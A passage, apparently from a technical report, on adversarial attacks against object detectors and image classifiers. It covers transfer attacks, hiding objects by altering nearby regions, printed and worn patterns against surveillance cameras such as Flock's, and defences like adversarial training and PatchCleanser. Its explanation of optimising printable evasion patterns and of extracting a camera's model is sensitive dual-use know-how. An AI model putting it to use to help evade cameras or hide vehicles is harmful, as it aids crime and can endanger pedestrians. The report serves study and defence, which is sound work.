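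It lowered DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1% to 0.97% in ten iterations, with changes of up to 8 steps. A version that reverses the order of the weights lowered DINO's mAP from 56.8% to 1.44%. Random changes of the same size left DETR at 39.9% and DINO at 56.2%. The largest detector in the study has over a billion parameters, and its mAP still fell from 62.1% to 11.6%.

The attack also transferred between transformer detectors. Perturbations computed on DETR lowered a DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone from 49.2% to 12.2%, and those computed on that DINO lowered DETR to 12.4%. The two share a type of backbone, which may have helped. DINO's good results in the benchmark therefore seem to reflect a mismatch with the surrogates more than general robustness. An operator who relies on those results is assuming that attackers will keep computing perturbations on older detectors.

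Attacks can also fail to transfer between detectors for mundane reasons, such as a different implementation or resized images. In one of the benchmark's preliminary tests, TOG reduced the score of the YOLOv3 implementation it was computed on from 78.7% to 1.9%, but reduced another implementation's score only from 75.8% to 59.5%. An attack on DETR reduced its score to 13.2%, but resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised it to 66.6%.

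### Training detectors on attacked pictures

Winter and colleagues also trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN further on attacked images. The table shows YOLOv3's mAP after this training. The version of EBAD used here is stronger than the benchmark's, with changes of up to 50 steps.

| Pictures used for further training | No attack | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Unaltered | 75.8% | 28.1% | 8.3% |
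| EBAD | 68.7% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% |

Training on OSFD alone only slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures and also helped against EBAD. Training on the mixture of two attacks worked nearly as well against each attack as training on that attack alone, probably because one attack mainly disturbs locations and the other labels. Adding unaltered pictures to the training set reduced robustness much more than it improved accuracy without attack. When only a quarter of the training pictures had CAA perturbations instead of all of them, the score without attack rose by 2 points, but the score under OSFD fell from 53% to 23%.

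These gains may not hold against an attacker who adapts, for example by using the retrained weights to compute new perturbations. The benchmark gives no figure for that case. It also does not report that the attacks were recomputed for the retrained detectors, and one result suggests they were not: the detector trained on OSFD scored slightly higher under a weak version of CAA (73.9%) than on unaltered pictures.

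### Changing one object to hide another

The 2023 study suggested that an attacker could hide a vehicle by changing the wall behind it. Li and Shafto (2024) ran the closest test on detectors in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*. They altered one object in a picture to make the detector fail on another object that did not overlap it. Their motive was as much legal as technical, since someone who puts a sticker on a bench and causes a car to miss a stop sign can claim that the sticker was art.

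The experiments used TOG with full access to five detectors, and altered only the box around one object to attack another, the target. The attack could use any colours inside the box, but limiting changes to about 13 steps per colour value reduced success only slightly. In the main experiment, both objects were chosen at random in 4,000 COCO images per setting. The attack worked to some extent on every detector, but the odds of hiding an object from RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN or Cascade R-CNN were between a tenth and a fifth of those for YOLOv3. Success rose when the altered object was larger or closer to the target, and when the detector was less confident about the target before the attack.

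A real attacker would choose favourable conditions, so Li and Shafto also tested two such cases, using 200 pictures per setting. In the first, the detector's confidence in the target was below 50%, the altered object filled more than a quarter of the picture, and the gap between it and the target was less than a quarter of the picture's width or height. In the second, the attack altered an arbitrary square instead of an object. The figures for the square cover only cases where its side was more than 50% of the picture's width or height and the gap was less than 5%.

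| Detector | Backbone | Type of attack | Favourable pair of objects | Large square nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | Hide the target | over 90% | nearly 100% |
| SSD | VGG-16 | Hide the target | over 70% | nearly 100% |
| RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | Cause any error | over 60% | over 25% |

Li and Shafto recommend two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, for security-critical uses. These detectors may resist attacks because each of their features depends on a smaller part of the image, an explanation Nguyen and colleagues report from earlier work. But RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, resisted about as well, which Li and Shafto credit to its training loss. All three resistant detectors also use a ResNet-50 backbone with the same add-on for handling objects of different sizes. Neither YOLOv3 nor SSD uses this backbone, so it could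 explain the result equally well.

The experiments confirm that an attack can succeed without altering the target, at least when the attacker edits an image file and has full access to the detector. They are weaker evidence that changing a small region is enough, because the highest success rates required changes to about a quarter of the picture or more, far more than the circles in the 2023 study covered.

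### From classifiers to detectors

Detectors share the basic weakness of classifiers. An attacker with access to the weights can compute small changes to an image that reduce the scores of both YOLO and transformer detectors almost to zero, while random changes of the same size have little effect.

The size of an effect measured on a classifier does not predict the size of the effect on a detector. Suppose a change lowers confidence by 40 percentage points, roughly the average in the 2023 study, and the detector's threshold is 0.25. A detection that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.5 and stays in the output, but one that starts at 0.6 falls to 0.2 and is removed, unless a duplicate detection of the same object stays above the threshold. In a classifier, the same drop changes the predicted label only if another label overtakes the correct one.

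It is also uncertain how often one perturbation works on both classifiers and detectors. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches designed against convolutional detectors on transformer classifiers. The patches succeeded between 40% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the classifier, but the study did not compare them with random patterns, so some of the errors may come from covering part of the picture. The most important case here is the reverse, in which an attacker computes a perturbation on a public classifier and uses it against a detector with the same backbone.

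A developer who builds a detector on a public backbone should therefore expect it to be fragile, but cannot predict from classifier tests how often it will fail or whether it will miss objects, mislabel them or report ones that are not there. To measure how often each failure occurs, the developer has to attack the finished detector. To measure the delay an attack causes, the developer has to test the whole system, including the tracker.

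## Printed patterns and attacks on cameras in use

Most of the attacks described so far edit an image file. Someone who wants to fool a roadside camera usually has no access to its files, so they have to change the scene with a printed sheet, a garment or a vinyl wrap. In 2023, Farlow and colleagues proposed hiding objects in a city this way, but they did not test the idea with real objects and cameras.

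### What printing and filming do to a pattern

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and ink looks different in sunlight, in shade and under a street lamp. These shifts are usually much larger than the changes a typical gradient attack makes to each pixel's colour values, which are limited to a few steps out of 255, so a faint perturbation rarely works once printed. Physical attacks therefore mostly use bold patterns that anyone nearby can see.

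Distance removes detail. Suppose that a camera takes frames 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. An object $w$ metres wide at a distance of $D$ metres then covers this many pixels across:

$$\frac{1{,}920\,w}{2D\tan 30^\circ}$$

A shirt 50 centimetres wide appears about 83 pixels wide at 10 metres and 17 pixels wide at 50 metres. If the detector first shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, the shirt's width falls to 28 and 6 pixels respectively, and 6 pixels are too few to show a fine pattern.

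Other effects add to the loss. A flat pattern looks narrower from the side, and cloth folds and stretches as its wearer walks. Lens blur, movement and video compression smooth away fine texture.

Video also gives the operator many chances to detect a car. If a pattern hides a car in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, it hides the car in all 30 of 30 frames only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30}$). Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be higher, but a pattern that works in most frames can still fail on most journeys if one detection is enough to log the car.

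### Optimising for many views at once

To survive these changes, attackers use optimisation over expected transformations, usually called expectation over transformation or EOT. They look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\,c\big(t(x,p)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $x$ is a scene, and $t$ is a randomly chosen set of conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness. The image $t(x,p)$ is the picture a camera would take of the scene under those conditions, with the pattern in it. The term $c$ is the detector's confidence in the object the attacker wants to hide, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenes and conditions.

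Nobody can average over every possible view, so each step uses a random sample of $K$ views:

$$p \;\leftarrow\; p - \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_p\, c\big(t_k(x_k,p)\big)$$

The program pastes the current pattern into $K$ pictures, each with its own conditions, and computes how the confidence in each picture responds to each colour in the pattern. It then changes the pattern by the average of these responses, scaled by the step size $\alpha$. An attacker without gradients can try variations of the pattern and keep those that lower the average confidence.

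Suppose that pattern A lowers the confidence to 0.05 from straight ahead but only to 0.85 from nine other angles, while pattern B lowers it to 0.40 from all ten. The averages are 0.77 and 0.40, so the method selects B, even though A is more effective from straight ahead.

Designers often add two penalties to keep the pattern printable. One grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine speckle. The other measures how far each colour $p_i$ in the pattern is from the nearest colour in the printer's range $C$:

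$$\text{NPS}(p) = \sum_i \min_{q \in C} \lVert p_i - q \rVert$$

EOT prepares a pattern only for the conditions included in the simulation. For clothing, designers can film a moving shirt, track how the cloth deforms and apply the same deformations to candidate patterns. If they leave out an effect such as headlight glare, the pattern may fail when that effect occurs. A pattern that works well on average can also fail completely from some angles, which matters when a camera sees a car from several angles as it passes.

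### Earlier tests on people, posters and cars

The World Economic Forum (2019) reported on a colourful patch from engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium, which people could print and hang around their necks to avoid being spotted by person detectors. *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models* describes tests of ten patches on posters at 15 locations, and of patterned sweatshirts. The sweatshirts worked against the detector YOLOv2 about half the time, and attacks on detectors were less reliable than attacks on classifiers.

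In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) made patches and placed them on or near real cars. The patches significantly reduced a detector's performance on aerial images. They name lighting, weather, the seasons and distance to the camera as obstacles to such attacks, particularly for satellite images.

A patch that hides an aircraft or a car may itself be easy to find. Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, pasted ten published patches into 1,667 satellite image tiles at random sizes and positions, and trained a detector to recognise the patches. On 1,029 other images, it achieved an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

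$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is close to 1 only if the detector finds nearly all the patches and raises hardly any false alarms. An operator could therefore treat a patch as a sign that someone is hiding something. However, the test used the same ten designs as the training data, and the patches were digital overlays, not photographs of printed ones. The result is good evidence that an operator can recognise known patches, but it doesn't show that a detector would recognise a new design.

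Conspicuous patterns also attract human attention. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt designed to avoid this, which looks plain black until a built-in heater makes its pattern appear.

### The camera cases of 2026

The tests that attracted attention in 2026 range from measured experiments to single demonstrations.

| What the testers used | Who ran the test | System | Reported result | Kind of evidence |
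|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned garments | noRecognition project | Person detector taken from a commercial camera | No detection in 148 of 240 trials | Measurement in simulation |
| Patterned Toyota, August | noRecognition and Donut Media | Live Flock camera | Software logged no vehicle | One public demonstration |
| Patterned Toyota, September report | noRecognition and Donut Media | Flock camera | Detection until the wrap also covered the windows | Filmed demonstration |
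| Patterned shirt | Its designer, Simon Weckert | YOLO | No detection of the wearer | Designer's own account |
| Repeated patterns | University of Florida and two Japanese universities | Stereo cameras | Part of a vehicle appeared too close | Experiment, published without error figures in a press release |

### noRecognition and its 31 million tests

Bill Swearingen, a security professional, spent about a year on noRecognition, a project to design patterns that stop software from detecting people and vehicles. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), a reinforcement learning model generates a pattern, tests it against detection software and adjusts it if the software still detects the object. Swearingen says the project has run about 31 million tests and beaten all 11 detection algorithms it tried.

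Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) makes clear that the tests were digital. The 31 million tests did not necessarily cover 31 million different patterns. If each pattern was tested once against all 11 algorithms, there were fewer than 3 million patterns. The patterns could also together beat every algorithm without any single pattern beating all 11. Swearingen told the magazine that a pattern that works on one model often fails on others, and that the search for one that works on many continues.

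hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about the project's research, gives the most specific results. In simulation, full-coverage garments avoided detection in 61.7% of 240 trials against a person detector taken from commercial camera software. If the trials were independent, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The rate against the public version of YOLOv5 was 90%, so testing only on a public model might have made the patterns look more effective than they were.

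Two strengths of the project's method are that its trials used people who had not helped design the pattern and compared each patterned garment with a solid black one of the same size. This comparison matters because any large garment hides part of the body. If black cloth prevents detection in 10% of trials and the pattern in 65%, the pattern accounts for only 55 percentage points. It is unclear from the blog post whether the 61.7% was calculated before or after this subtraction.

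In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) calls the results promising but reports "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". The size of these gaps is hard to judge because hamradio.my gives no success rate for printed garments against real cameras. It lists folds in the fabric and distance as causes.

Swearingen also had better access than most attackers. According to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), he extracted the detection model from a Flock camera and found that it was a version of YOLOv5. With the extracted model, the project could test patterns as often as needed without anyone noticing. The finding also supports the general concern about products built on public models, since the camera's detector belongs to a family that anyone can download.

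Headlines about such projects often overstate the test results. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* describes a shirt, made in response to a surveillance trial at a Berlin square, that AI video systems "cannot" detect. The only test it mentions used YOLO, not the system at the square. Biometric Update's *Biometrics researchers play too fast and loose with flashy findings* covers a study that found credulous reporting on almost any laboratory attack of this kind.

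### The patterned Toyota

Flock's roadside cameras log licence plates and other details of passing cars. *Vigilantism comes for Flock* (Whittaker, 2026) puts the number in the United States at 135,000 or more. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris, wrapped in a noRecognition pattern, past one of these cameras. *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software "logged nothing", though Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* cautioned that this was a single test and that the video had not yet been released.

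A later article, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras*, reports a weaker effect. Without a wrap, the camera's software detected a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves a photograph only if this confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered its whole body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops attributes the difficulty to the other details that Flock's system uses, including the wheels and the car's heat.

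If the 75% threshold is right, the attack needed to lower confidence by only 15 points or a little more, far less than the 40-point average drop that Farlow's team reported for a few small circles in image files. A pattern over the entire body of a real car could not reliably lower confidence even that much. The systems and measures differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that results from image files will hold on the street.

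It is also unclear how much the pattern contributed to the final success. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them with plain vinyl might have lowered the confidence too. The Carscoops articles mention no test with a plain wrap, which would have served the same purpose as the black garment in the clothing trials.

The number of passes also matters, and neither report gives it. A wrap that works only 5% of the time would still succeed on about one pass in 20.

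Neither Carscoops nor Cluley reports a response from Flock to the test. Donut Media and noRecognition worked together on both demonstrations, and nobody else appears to have published a test of the wrap. The demonstrations are reasonable evidence that a printed covering can sometimes stop this camera from triggering, but they give no success rate.

### Stripes and depth

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida attacked a different part of machine vision. Some vehicles, drones and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the size of this shift, $d$, gives the object's distance:

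$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

$Z$ is the distance, $B$ the gap between the cameras and $f$ the focal length in pixels. To find $d$, the software has to match each point in one picture with the same point in the other. On a striped surface, several positions match almost equally well.

For example, if two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 30 centimetres apart and face a surface 10 metres away, the correct shift between their pictures is 30 pixels. Vertical stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres on the surface repeat every 10 pixels in each picture. A match that is off by one repeat gives a shift of 40 or 20 pixels, which makes the surface appear 7.5 or 15 metres away.

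In a driving test described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system judged part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place could be enough. The team found this weakness in multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They used simulations as well as a real vehicle at a controlled site, but the announcement doesn't say how often the attack worked or how large the errors were.

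Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, which makes the finding more credible as a safety problem. The finding is weaker evidence about pretrained classifiers and detectors, because the error comes from ambiguity in matching two pictures and also affects algorithms that are not trained on data.

### Privacy or evasion

Most people who buy these patterns probably see themselves as avoiding surveillance rather than attacking a system. Swearingen began the project after feeling uneasy about cameras at a protest and describes the patterns as a way to "opt out of being tracked". By 4 September 2026, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for the project's clothing, according to rawveg.

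Their concerns have some basis. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) cites data showing that US police departments had used Flock's network at least hundreds of times to search for particular people rather than cars. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports that some officers used the technology to stalk their wives. It also cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false alarms. Drivers can't opt out of such errors. Whittaker reports that cutting down cameras is increasingly common, and changing a car's appearance is less destructive.

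To an operator, the same pattern is a means of evasion. Police use these cameras to find stolen cars and people they are looking for, and a pattern that hides a protester would hide a car thief equally well. The software cannot determine why someone is wearing it. A pattern on a car would also make the car harder for police to find if it were stolen. A garment that defeats a street camera's person detector might also endanger its wearer by defeating a similar detector in a car that is supposed to brake for pedestrians.

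The wearer may gain less than expected, because a person watching the footage still sees the car or the protester, and an unusual pattern makes either easier to pick out. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* also points out that hiding from a person detector is a different problem from defeating face recognition. Cluley notes that the project leaves number plates uncovered because covering them is illegal, and that it is unclear whether patterned bodywork could become an offence.

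Schneier (2026) is sceptical for another reason. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, he worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater", because sellers have not tested it seriously and a software update could make it useless. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera companies cannot train on them. This may keep the patterns effective for longer, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well they work.

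### How much an unskilled attacker can do

Buying a pattern takes no technical skill, and an independent test suggests that some patterns on sale work. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter set up a popular consumer camera to send an alert whenever it detected a person, then walked past it with and without various products. All the garments from one seller and all four products from another prevented the alert. Special glasses did not, but they defeated face recognition on an iPhone. The garments failed against a different model, which recognises people by their posture.

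This is the most direct evidence that someone without expertise can fool a camera in ordinary use. But it comes from one tester and one home camera, and the review doesn't give the number of times the reporter walked past in each garment. The reporter also didn't compare the garments with plain clothes of the same shape. A buyer can't know what model a street camera runs, so the result may not apply there.

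Making a pattern at home is harder. Two Six Technologies describes an attempt to fool a detector with cardboard squares and face masks covered in duct tape. The attempt took some programming and used a simulation to decide where to put them. It failed because the squares would not stay in place and face the camera, and because the angle and lighting varied.

To make such attacks easier to carry out, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face patterns defined only by colour, shape and angle, which people could reproduce easily. But in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) compared disguises in real-life conditions with earlier computing research and concluded that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

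There is some evidence that an unskilled person can evade a particular camera with a product someone else designed, but little evidence that they could reliably defeat a camera of their choice. The Toyota wrap took an expert about a year of work, with access to a model from the camera, and the car's windows still had to be covered. The evidence is weakest for the 2023 proposal to hide a vehicle by changing a few small areas of its surroundings. None of these physical tests involved using this method against a street camera, and it would probably be hard, since hiding a car is difficult even with a pattern over its whole body.

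## What developers can do to harden a model

An operator can change a camera's surroundings or check its output, but only the developer can make the model less likely to give a wrong answer. The easiest time to do this is before training, when the developer chooses a backbone.

### Choosing a more robust backbone

A more robust backbone doesn't have to be larger. DINOv2-S, for example, resists simple image changes better than the slightly larger ResNet-50, though gradient attacks still defeat both. The two models also need similar amounts of computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists 4.1 billion operations per image for ResNet-50 and 4.6 billion for ViT-S, a transformer about the size of DINOv2-S. DINOv2-S needs somewhat more than a standard ViT-S because it divides images into smaller patches.

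To defend against that threat, a developer needs a backbone trained to resist attacks. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for such training, notes a shortage of robust pretrained models for ImageNet. Singh and colleagues have published theirs, so some developers can download a robust model instead of training one.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training pursues the min-max goal introduced earlier, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$, by alternating between the maximization and the minimization. For each batch of images, the training program runs a few steps of projected gradient descent to find perturbations that fool the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It can't reuse perturbations for long, because the model becomes vulnerable to different ones as its weights change.

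Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Training with $K$ attack steps per update therefore takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, or four times as much with three steps. The finished model runs at its normal speed.

Singh and colleagues showed how much the details matter. They trained ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters, after changing its first layers to read the image through overlapping windows instead of separate tiles. The attack budget was 4/255. Each row below adds one change to the row above.

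| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights, 50 passes through ImageNet | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Starting from an ordinary trained classifier | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| With heavier cropping, mixing and recolouring of training pictures | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% |

The second row shows that developers who already have an ordinary pretrained model are better off starting from it than from random weights, even though it has no robustness of its own.

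### The best ImageNet results

The highest robust accuracy comes from much larger models and datasets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with about a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. Most of the training used pictures only 84 pixels wide and a weak attack. A much shorter second stage used full-sized pictures and a three-step attack. The team estimates that training without these savings would have required about 20 times as much computation.

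The next table compares models under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Training compute is in units of $10^{19}$ operations. The compute figures for the two smallest models are calculated here from their training schedules, using the formula that reproduces Wang's figures. Those for the two ConvNeXt models exclude the ordinary training they started from.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Training cost |
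|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 65.9% | 33.2% | 0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, modified | 29 million | 72.7% | 50.2% | 0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, modified | 89 million | 75.2% | 56.3% | 2.0 |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 78.9% | 59.6% | 5.3 |
| ViT-g, Wang and colleagues | 1,013 million | 83.9% | 71.0% | 63.4 |

The modified ConvNeXt-T is 17 points more robust than a ResNet-50 of similar size, so a developer who can't use a large model still gains a lot from a newer design. Making a model larger without adding training data helps less. When Wang's team replaced a large transformer with a huge one, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose by 0.2 points with the standard ImageNet training set, but by 2.2 points with a set about ten times larger.

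The public leaderboard, RobustBench, is somewhat behind. The newest model in any of the rankings that Bunzel (2026) studied dated from 2024. That paper, *VanillaBench*, lists RobustBench's top ImageNet model in July 2026 as a Swin-L with an added operation called MeanSparse, which had 78.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 62.1% robust accuracy. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, where the budget is 8/255, the corresponding figures for RobustBench's leader in April 2026 were 93.7% and 73.7%.

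### What the robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the robust model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, but not the accuracy of the same design with ordinary training. Bunzel compared the two for the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench. On unaltered pictures, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or the closest matching design. Their robust accuracy averaged 46.7%.

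Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen and how much they cost. Suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong. Let $g$ be the accuracy lost on unaltered pictures, $r$ the robust accuracy, and $k$ the cost of an error on an attacked picture relative to an ordinary error. The robust model is the better choice if the share of attacked pictures is above

$$a = \frac{g}{g + k\,r}$$

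Let $a$ be the share of pictures that must be attacks for adversarial training to break even. With Bunzel's averages, $a$ is about 15% if errors on attacked and ordinary pictures are equally harmful, a far higher share than most products would ever receive. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, $a$ falls to about 0.18%, or one picture in 550. Adversarial training therefore makes sense for a system that people have strong reasons to fool, but makes little sense for an app that identifies garden plants.

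### Attacks outside the training budget

Robustness declines quickly once the attacker exceeds the budget used in training. A version of Singh's modified ConvNeXt-B, trained at a budget of 4/255, had a robust accuracy of 56.1% at that budget but only 30.4% at 8/255. Further training at 8/255 raised robust accuracy at that budget to 33.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 75.9% to 71.7%.

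A different kind of budget causes a similar problem. Singh's team also tested attacks whose changes could add up to at most 75, where moving one colour value across its full range counts as 1. An attacker can stay within that limit by completely changing a few pixels. Against such attacks, the most robust ConvNeXt-T kept only 24.2% accuracy, and Wang's largest model kept 46.7%. These models may also be vulnerable to the 2023 scattered-region attack, which concentrates its changes too, but nobody appears to have tested it on them.

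A robust model also does not necessarily classify pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust classifiers gave different labels with high confidence. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used in the study matched people's choices about half the time, but the design guarantees an average of 50%, because exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers matches the person's choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

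### Training on varied distortions

Training on visible distortions takes less computation because it doesn't require computing an attack for every picture. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, the ETH Zurich team trained three copies of an ImageNet ResNet50 for three more passes through the data. They laid patterns of nested polygons over half of the training pictures at 25% opacity. The first copy trained on one pattern in one colour scheme, the second on the same pattern in two colour schemes, and the third on random patterns in those two schemes.

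The resistance carried over to patterns with other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to colour schemes missing from the training pictures. The first copy is the fine-tuned ResNet50 that did about as well as DINOv2-B in the comparison with people, which used a different pattern at twice the opacity the copy had trained on.

An attacker can change the colours of an overlay in a minute. Training on overlays in two colour schemes evidently didn't teach the model to ignore colour, though training on more might work better. The developer would still have to guess what attackers will vary next, and in Google's obfuscation benchmark, training on 19 kinds of edit hardly helped against three new ones. Training on known edits suits a developer who keeps seeing the same trick and can retrain when it changes.

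### Cleaning the input

Some developers can't retrain the backbone. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, which connects a frozen image encoder to a language model. Adversarially training the encoder would mean retraining the whole system. Such developers can instead use input cleaning, which alters each picture before the model receives it, for instance by compressing it, blurring it or reducing its colours.

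The cleaning method in that paper is Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which let old printers and screens imitate many shades with few. It rounds each colour value to the nearest of a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels, so each area keeps roughly the same average colour. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 steps apart. If an attacker raises a value by 4 steps, plain rounding usually still gives the original level, which removes the change.

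Dithering protects a model less than it appears to. About one value in nine is close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and each of those values moves by 36 steps, so the average shift over many values is still 4 steps. Spreading the rounding errors preserves averages even better. A model that only added up weighted colour values would therefore be about as vulnerable as before. Dithering can help a deep network only by breaking up the fine pattern of the perturbation, and an attacker who knows about the dithering can allow for that. It also removes some detail from every picture.

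Patch removal is a more selective form of cleaning, in which a program looks for a suspicious area, such as one with unusually busy colours, and blacks it out before the classifier runs. Van Etten's detector for satellite images found known patches almost perfectly, so removal can work against designs already in circulation. It fails if the attacker makes a patch the program doesn't detect, and a false alarm may erase the object the model was supposed to identify.

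### A certified defence against patches

A certified defence proves, without having to recognise the patch, that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer for a particular test picture, whatever the patch's position or content. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by covering parts of the picture, and it works with any classifier.

The developer first chooses the largest patch to defend against, then lays out a grid of square masks so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. For a patch of 20 by 20 pixels on a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, 36 masks of 38 by 38 pixels are enough.

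1. It applies each mask separately and records the 36 labels. If they all agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If the label stays the same under every second mask, the program returns it.
3. If no minority label survives, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as "cat". Most masks leave some of the patch visible, so the majority label is "cat", but the classifier outputs "dog" when a mask covers the whole patch. The patch stays covered when a second mask is added to that picture, so the classifier still outputs "dog" and the program returns that label.

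To certify a test picture, the developer takes the unattacked version, applies each mask alone and every pair of masks, and checks that the classifier always gives the correct label. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions. If all are correct, no permitted patch can succeed, because some mask covers the patch, and under that mask the classifier gives the correct label whatever second mask the program adds. The second step rejects any wrong minority label, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. The program therefore returns the correct label, either as the majority or as the only minority label not rejected.

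On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with about 55% for earlier certified defences. It certified 62.1% of test pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Certifying a picture requires its correct label, so for a new picture in use, the developer knows only how often the guarantee held in testing.

PatchCleanser's guarantee can cover very few pictures when a small detail decides the label. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German traffic signs, where one mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it certified only 4.8% of 2,000 test pictures. They then trained the network on pictures covered by random pairs of the same masks, with one mask placed near the centre half the time.

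| ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser | Unaltered pictures | Pictures with a computed patch | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Training with masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

Without any defence, the normally trained network classified 76.6% of the patched pictures correctly, and adding PatchCleanser lowered its accuracy slightly. After training with masks, accuracy against the most damaging patch of this size must be at least 60.0%, which the certificates guarantee, and at most 85.7%, the accuracy measured under one actual attack. That attack used digital patches designed against the undefended network, so a patch designed against the defence might do more damage.

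PatchCleanser's main practical drawback is that it is slow. It makes at least 36 predictions for an unaltered picture instead of one, and in one test in *PatchCURE* (2023) it processed 3.8 pictures per second, too slow for ordinary video. Using fewer, larger masks is faster but lowers both accuracy and the share of certified pictures.

PatchCleanser is also poorly suited to the 2023 scattered-region attack. Four separate circles can cover the same 2% of a picture as one patch, but one mask can't hide them all, so a guarantee against a single patch gives little assurance against small changes in several places. The method can handle several patches by treating every combination of masks as a single mask. For four circles 18 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture, a six-by-six grid of mask positions needs masks 52 pixels wide and has 58,905 combinations of four. Certifying one picture would take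 about 1.7 billion predictions, and the classifier would have to be right with up to 43% of the picture hidden.

### Why many published defences failed

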